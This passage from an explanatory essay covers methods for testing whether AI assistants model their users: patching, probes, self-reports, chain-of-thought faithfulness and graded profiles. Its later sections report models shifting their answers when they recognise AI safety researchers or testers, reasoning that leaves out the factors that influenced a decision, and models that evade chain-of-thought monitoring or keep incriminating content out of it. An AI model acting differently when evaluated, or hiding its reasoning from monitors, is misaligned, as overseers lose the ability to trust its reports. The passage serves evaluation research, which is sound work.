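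The usual way of finding a direction makes such facts hard to study because it averages over many conversations, which discards what is specific to each. Yan and colleagues' results suggest that the discarded part is large. They tried to reconstruct the change in activations caused by two kinds of hint together from the changes caused by each kind alone. The average score, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, was 0.646 when all the changes came from the same scenario, but 0.095 when the single-hint changes came from a different scenario with the same kinds of hint.

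Patching between two matched conversations avoids the averaging. The tester can reuse the two sentences that have the same words but differ in whether Ana or her brother has the injured knee, and follow each with the same request for a running plan. The tester then copies activations from the conversation where Ana is injured into the other, at some point after the sentence about the knee. If the plan becomes gentler, the copied activations carry information about whose knee is injured.

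The tester can then repeat the patch with other requests. If the model stores one record of Ana's injury, the patch should also change its advice on stairs and squash, but not its answers to 17 × 23 or to questions about her city. If only the running plan changes, the model may store the injury separately for different topics, or the information may reach the other answers through activations the tester did not copy.

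## Reaching a verdict when outputs, self-reports and internal evidence disagree

A tester who has compared the assistant's outputs and searched its activations may find that the two kinds of evidence disagree. The results can combine in four ways, and each combination calls for a different next test.

| Outputs for Ana and Ben | Search of the activations | Example | Likely explanations | Next test |
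|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | Finds a representation that the assistant uses | Ana's plan is gentler, and changing "injured" to "healthy" inside the model lengthens it | The assistant models her injury, or it reacts to a group or a topic | Give the injury to her brother, then try other requests |
| Differ | Finds none | Ana's plan is gentler, but no probe or intervention locates the injury | The search missed it, many small reactions to wording add up, or the difference has another cause, such as her account number | Repeat the comparison on several accounts, then copy large blocks of activations |
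| Match | Finds a representation | Both get 391 for 17 × 23, but a probe detects Ana's injury | The injury is irrelevant to the request, the assistant has instructions not to personalise, or it never uses the information | Ask for something to which the knee matters, then intervene |
| Match | Finds none | Both get the same running plan, and probes find nothing | The note never reached the model, the model ignores it, or both tests are too weak | Check the input, then state the injury in the request itself |

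If an assistant has internal information about a user but answers a multiplication question the same way for everyone, the internal evidence and the output can look contradictory. Asking for a training plan will usually resolve this, because a suitable plan depends on the person. If no request brings out a difference, only an intervention on the internal information can show whether the assistant ignores it or uses it and still gives everyone the same answer, for example by checking each person against exceptions that nobody can meet.

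The outputs may differ even though the search for an internal record of the injury fails. If the note is the only difference between the two inputs, and the plans differ by more than chance, the activations must carry that difference, so copying all of Ana's activations into Ben's run would have to reproduce her plan. The tester can then copy progressively fewer activations until the effect disappears. If it fades gradually whichever activations the tester leaves out, the assistant probably has no single record of the injury.

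### Why a failed search is weak evidence of absence

How much a failed search proves depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the behavioural tests have made the tester 80% confident that the assistant represents Ana's injury. Suppose also that the search finds half of all existing representations and reports one by mistake 5% of the time. After a failed search, the probability that the representation exists is

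(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.68

so the tester should still think it probably exists. If the search found 95% of existing representations, the probability would fall to 0.17.

Testers rarely know this success rate, but they can estimate it by searching for facts that the assistant has been shown to use. For example, if changing the user's city reliably changes the assistant's restaurant recommendations, a good search should find the city. A method that finds five of ten such facts has a success rate of roughly 50%, and perhaps less for facts that are harder to express in a few words.

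Behavioural tests can also miss a real ability. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) warn in *Just aware enough* that this can happen with a single test, or with one that doesn't suit the system. They draw on a distinction between competence, the knowledge a system has, and performance, its use of that knowledge on one occasion. An assistant might leave out the advice about Ana's knee because its answers have a strict length limit.

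### Asking the assistant about its user

The simplest test is to ask the assistant what it knows about Ana. A correct answer is weak evidence that it models her if her stored note is part of the input, because the assistant can copy the answer from the note. A denial is also weak evidence that it doesn't, because the company may have told the assistant not to discuss stored notes. Direct questions can also miss information in the activations. Choi and colleagues identified users' genders somewhat better using a decoder on the activations than by asking directly.

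It is more informative to ask why Ana got her plan, and then check whether the explanation predicts what the assistant does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models. Each model answered questions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer about a similar person, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

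(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it preferred not to take action, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

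*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, calling it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection. It adds that answers and explanations can both vary when the same prompt is repeated, and that asking for an explanation can make the answer worse. A tester should therefore collect Ana's plans before asking about them, and ask about several. If the assistant says the runs are short because of her knee, and that explanation is accurate, it should plan longer runs once the note says the knee has healed.

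### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If it mentions Ana's knee, the tester has some evidence of how the injury affected the plan. The injury may have affected the plan even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tests for influences that a model's reasoning leaves out. An attribute counts as one if changing it shifts the model's yes-or-no decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Repeating the attribute without giving it as a reason does not count as citing it, but dismissing it as irrelevant does.

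A tester could ask 100 questions about whether to take up various sports, once with the knee note and once with the kettle note. Suppose 24 answers change, with the knee note turning "yes" into "no" in 20 cases and "no" into "yes" in four. If the choice of note made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. If the reasoning cites the knee in only three of the 24 cases (12.5%), both conditions hold.

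Arcuschin and colleagues applied the test to seven models that decided on job, loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. Each attribute in their results met both conditions for at least one model, but in 83% of the remaining combinations of model and attribute, the reasoning cited the attribute. The people in these tests were applicants rather than users, so a separate study has to show whether models treat their users the same way.

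### Models that recognise their users

*User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026, is such a study. Zhong and colleagues used 280 user identities in four groups of 70:

- prominent people in AI, about a third of them safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- invented members of the general American population

Claude ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which gives the model the logged-in user's e-mail address. Each identity had its own address and a short memory file with the person's name and occupation. When asked directly what it knew about the user, Claude recalled specific achievements of 61% to 71% of the famous people, though it sometimes doubted whether the user was really that person.

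The main experiment had four tasks whose answers did not directly concern the user, with about 100 items each. Claude chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving hard exam questions, graded other answers from 1 to 10, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

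With prominent people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a problem, than with ordinary users. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower. The invented employees play the same role as Clara does for Ana, since each shares an employer with a prominent person but has an unknown name. They changed the results in the same direction but by less, so the employer explains only part of the effect.

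The effects for certain people were much larger than the averages. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads its character training, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often, and of the linguist Emily Bender's 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results describe how models react to names and imply nothing about the people named.

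The researchers then compared Askell with invented users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered the stated confidence of 22 of them, significantly for 16, and no model's stated confidence rose significantly.

They also used another model to check whether the written reasoning referred to who the user was. In the main experiment, it did so in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). In the comparison across models, the rate was below 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models but 63% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, another recent model. It was 64% for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5, both older models. Holmov and colleagues cite the study as finding that frontier models rarely mention their awareness of who the user is, which is true of the latest Claude and GPT models but not of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

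The 0.84% figure warrants caution because, for Claude Sonnet, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out remarks about the user. They also counted trials without reasoning as not mentioning the user. The checking model seems reliable. The researchers estimate from 74 hand-labelled examples that it finds 98% of references to the user, although the lower end of the interval is 74%.

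Switching the reasoning off gives better evidence. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence still fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points for prominent people in AI, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 points with reasoning, so most of the effect does not depend on written reasoning. When the researchers gave invented users a job description that involved testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, confidence fell by 3.8 points with reasoning but only 1.7 without it. For some of these users, the reasoning referred to the user's identity in as many as 25% of responses. Reading the reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal an effect that depends on it than one that does not.

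This doesn't necessarily mean that the models are concealing anything. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which reasoning was less revealing when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps leading to it. A small change in a confidence rating seems closer to the first case.

The study is good evidence that outputs depend on the user, and that the effect can be specific to one person. But a large shift for one identity does not prove that the model recognised the person. When the researchers repeated the experiment on GLM-5.2, the second-largest shift was for an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers did not examine activations, so the study does not show whether the shifts come from a representation of the user inside the models.

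### What developers reported about reasoning in 2026

Developers themselves report that written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in a code, but concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

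In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compare these findings with those of two other developers. Anthropic reported that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its reasoning slightly better than an earlier model. In its audits, Anthropic also consistently finds some reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer, although it finds less in more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but found that its reasoning was legible and that, after allowing for length, it could control that reasoning no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro could. The developers use different tests, so these results don't show which model's reasoning is most reliable. The results also mostly concern harmful behaviour, and a model might be more open about harmless details,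 such as a user's knee.

Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test:

- The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. The tester can add the note about the knee and see whether the reasoning mentions it when the plan changes.
- The model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't reflect that computation. The tester can change "injured" to "healthy" in the reasoning and see whether the plan follows.
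- The exact wording may carry hidden information. The tester can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model then does worse.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether outputs depend on a fact about the user, and whether they separate her from similar people | How the system stores the fact, and whether it holds facts that never affect its outputs |
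| Outputs and reasoning | Also whether the stated reasons mention the fact, and whether editing them changes the answer | Influences that the reasoning leaves out |
| Full activations | Also whether the model holds information that no output reveals, and whether changing it changes the answer | Whether the search missed something, and exactly what the altered activations represent |

Outputs alone can reveal much of what a personalised agent has retained about a user. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents UMPeek, a method that infers this information from the agent's choices. When a choice has several possible explanations, UMPeek uses follow-up requests to decide between them. For example, if Ana's assistant recommends swimming, it might have stored that she has a bad knee or that she likes water, and a question about squash would help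 to show which. The method worked with several storage systems because it relies on how the information affects the agent's choices, whatever format the information is stored in.

The middle level varies between providers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries of its reasoning models' reasoning. Google shows the full reasoning in one of its consoles but not to programs that call the model, and Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw text. But Zhong and colleagues had only summaries for Claude Sonnet, so a tester should check which kind of text each model returns.

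With full access, the tester can intervene on the system's internal representations. But an intervention can succeed even if the representation it changes is of knee injuries in general, so the tester still needs the comparison with Ana's brother.

### A yes-or-no verdict or a graded profile

Meertens and colleagues argue for graded profiles when evaluating a related property, awareness, which they define as a system's ability to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action. They prefer this term to "consciousness", which people tend to treat as either present or absent. A delivery robot might be good at tracking where things are but poor at noticing its own faults, and a single verdict would not show that difference.

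They require an evaluation to suit the system's domain, cover several dimensions, work for single systems as well as groups, and predict performance on tasks while providing some information about more general abilities. Their provisional dimensions are spatial, temporal, metacognitive, agentive and self-awareness. Modelling other people has no dimension of its own, although they mention it under metacognition and suggest that social dimensions may matter more for language models.

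A tester assesses an ability by giving the system a battery of tasks and measuring how consistent it is across trials, how well it handles disturbances and whether it succeeds in new conditions. For a user model, the tester could repeat the request for a plan, add irrelevant remarks, and ask about a sport that no earlier test covered. Meertens and colleagues judge systems mainly by behaviour because different mechanisms may produce the same ability. They present this as a choice of method and do not deny that mechanisms matter.

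A profile suits user models because an assistant might keep track of injuries but confuse family members. More information is not always better. Meertens and colleagues describe a robot swarm that did not perform best when it had the most detailed information about both box locations and its own faults. Similarly, an assistant that mentioned Ana's knee in her letter to the bank would be worse than one that left it out.

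But profiles have drawbacks. Meertens and colleagues leave the choice of tasks and measures to others, and a profile based only on behaviour cannot show whether an assistant holds information that it never uses. Someone who asks whether an assistant has inferred her medical condition needs a yes or no. If a tester averages the dimensions, a good result on one can hide a failure on another. For example, the output of the program that chooses plans by account number depends entirely on who is asking, but the program has no information about the runner.

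It seems best to give a yes-or-no verdict on each narrow claim, such as "The assistant represents Ana's knee injury", and use a profile to describe how reliably and widely the claim holds. "The assistant is human-aware" is too broad for a verdict because it doesn't specify which facts, which requests or which of the four claims it covers.

### A verdict on Ana and Ben's assistant

In an invented example, a tester with full access to the model states this claim in advance: when Ana has told the assistant about her injured knee, it represents the injury as hers and uses this information in its exercise advice.

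| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | In the first week, Ana's plans average 13 km and Ben's 21 km, and the difference follows the note when the tester exchanges the notes. Both users get 391 for 17 × 23. | Yes | A remark about a physiotherapy appointment has no effect, so the assistant may need an explicit statement. |
| Information | On new wordings, a probe distinguishes "my knee" from "my brother's knee" 94% of the time, compared with 50% for a text classifier. | Yes | A better text classifier might do as well as the probe. |
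| Use | Copying a few activations from the conversation about Ana's knee into the one about her brother's cuts her plan from 21 to 15 km. Copying activations about her city changes nothing. The first patch also changes the advice on squash, but not on shoes. | Yes, for running and squash | The patch accounts for 6 of the 8 km, so some of the effect takes another route. |
| Individuality | Clara, who matches Ana in age, sex and running history but has a healthy knee, gets 21 km. | Yes, for this fact | Another runner with the same injury might get Ana's plan. |

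The self-reports fit this verdict but add little to it. The assistant names the injury when the tester asks, but it could have copied the answer from the note. Its reasoning mentions the knee for four of Ana's six plans. The other two plans are just as gentle, so the missing mentions aren't evidence that the assistant failed to use the injury in writing them.

The tester can conclude that the assistant models Ana in one respect. It represents her knee as injured and uses this in at least two kinds of advice. Without the activations, the tester could report only that the advice depends on her injury and differs from the advice given to a similar healthy runner. Either way, the results would not show that the assistant knows her goals, her temperament or anything else about her.

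They also don't show whether the assistant updates its model of her. To find out, the tester could have Ana write that her knee has healed and then ask for another plan. If the runs in the new plan are still short, the assistant may have an outdated model of Ana, or it may be reacting to any mention of her knee. Reading and changing the same activations again would help show which.
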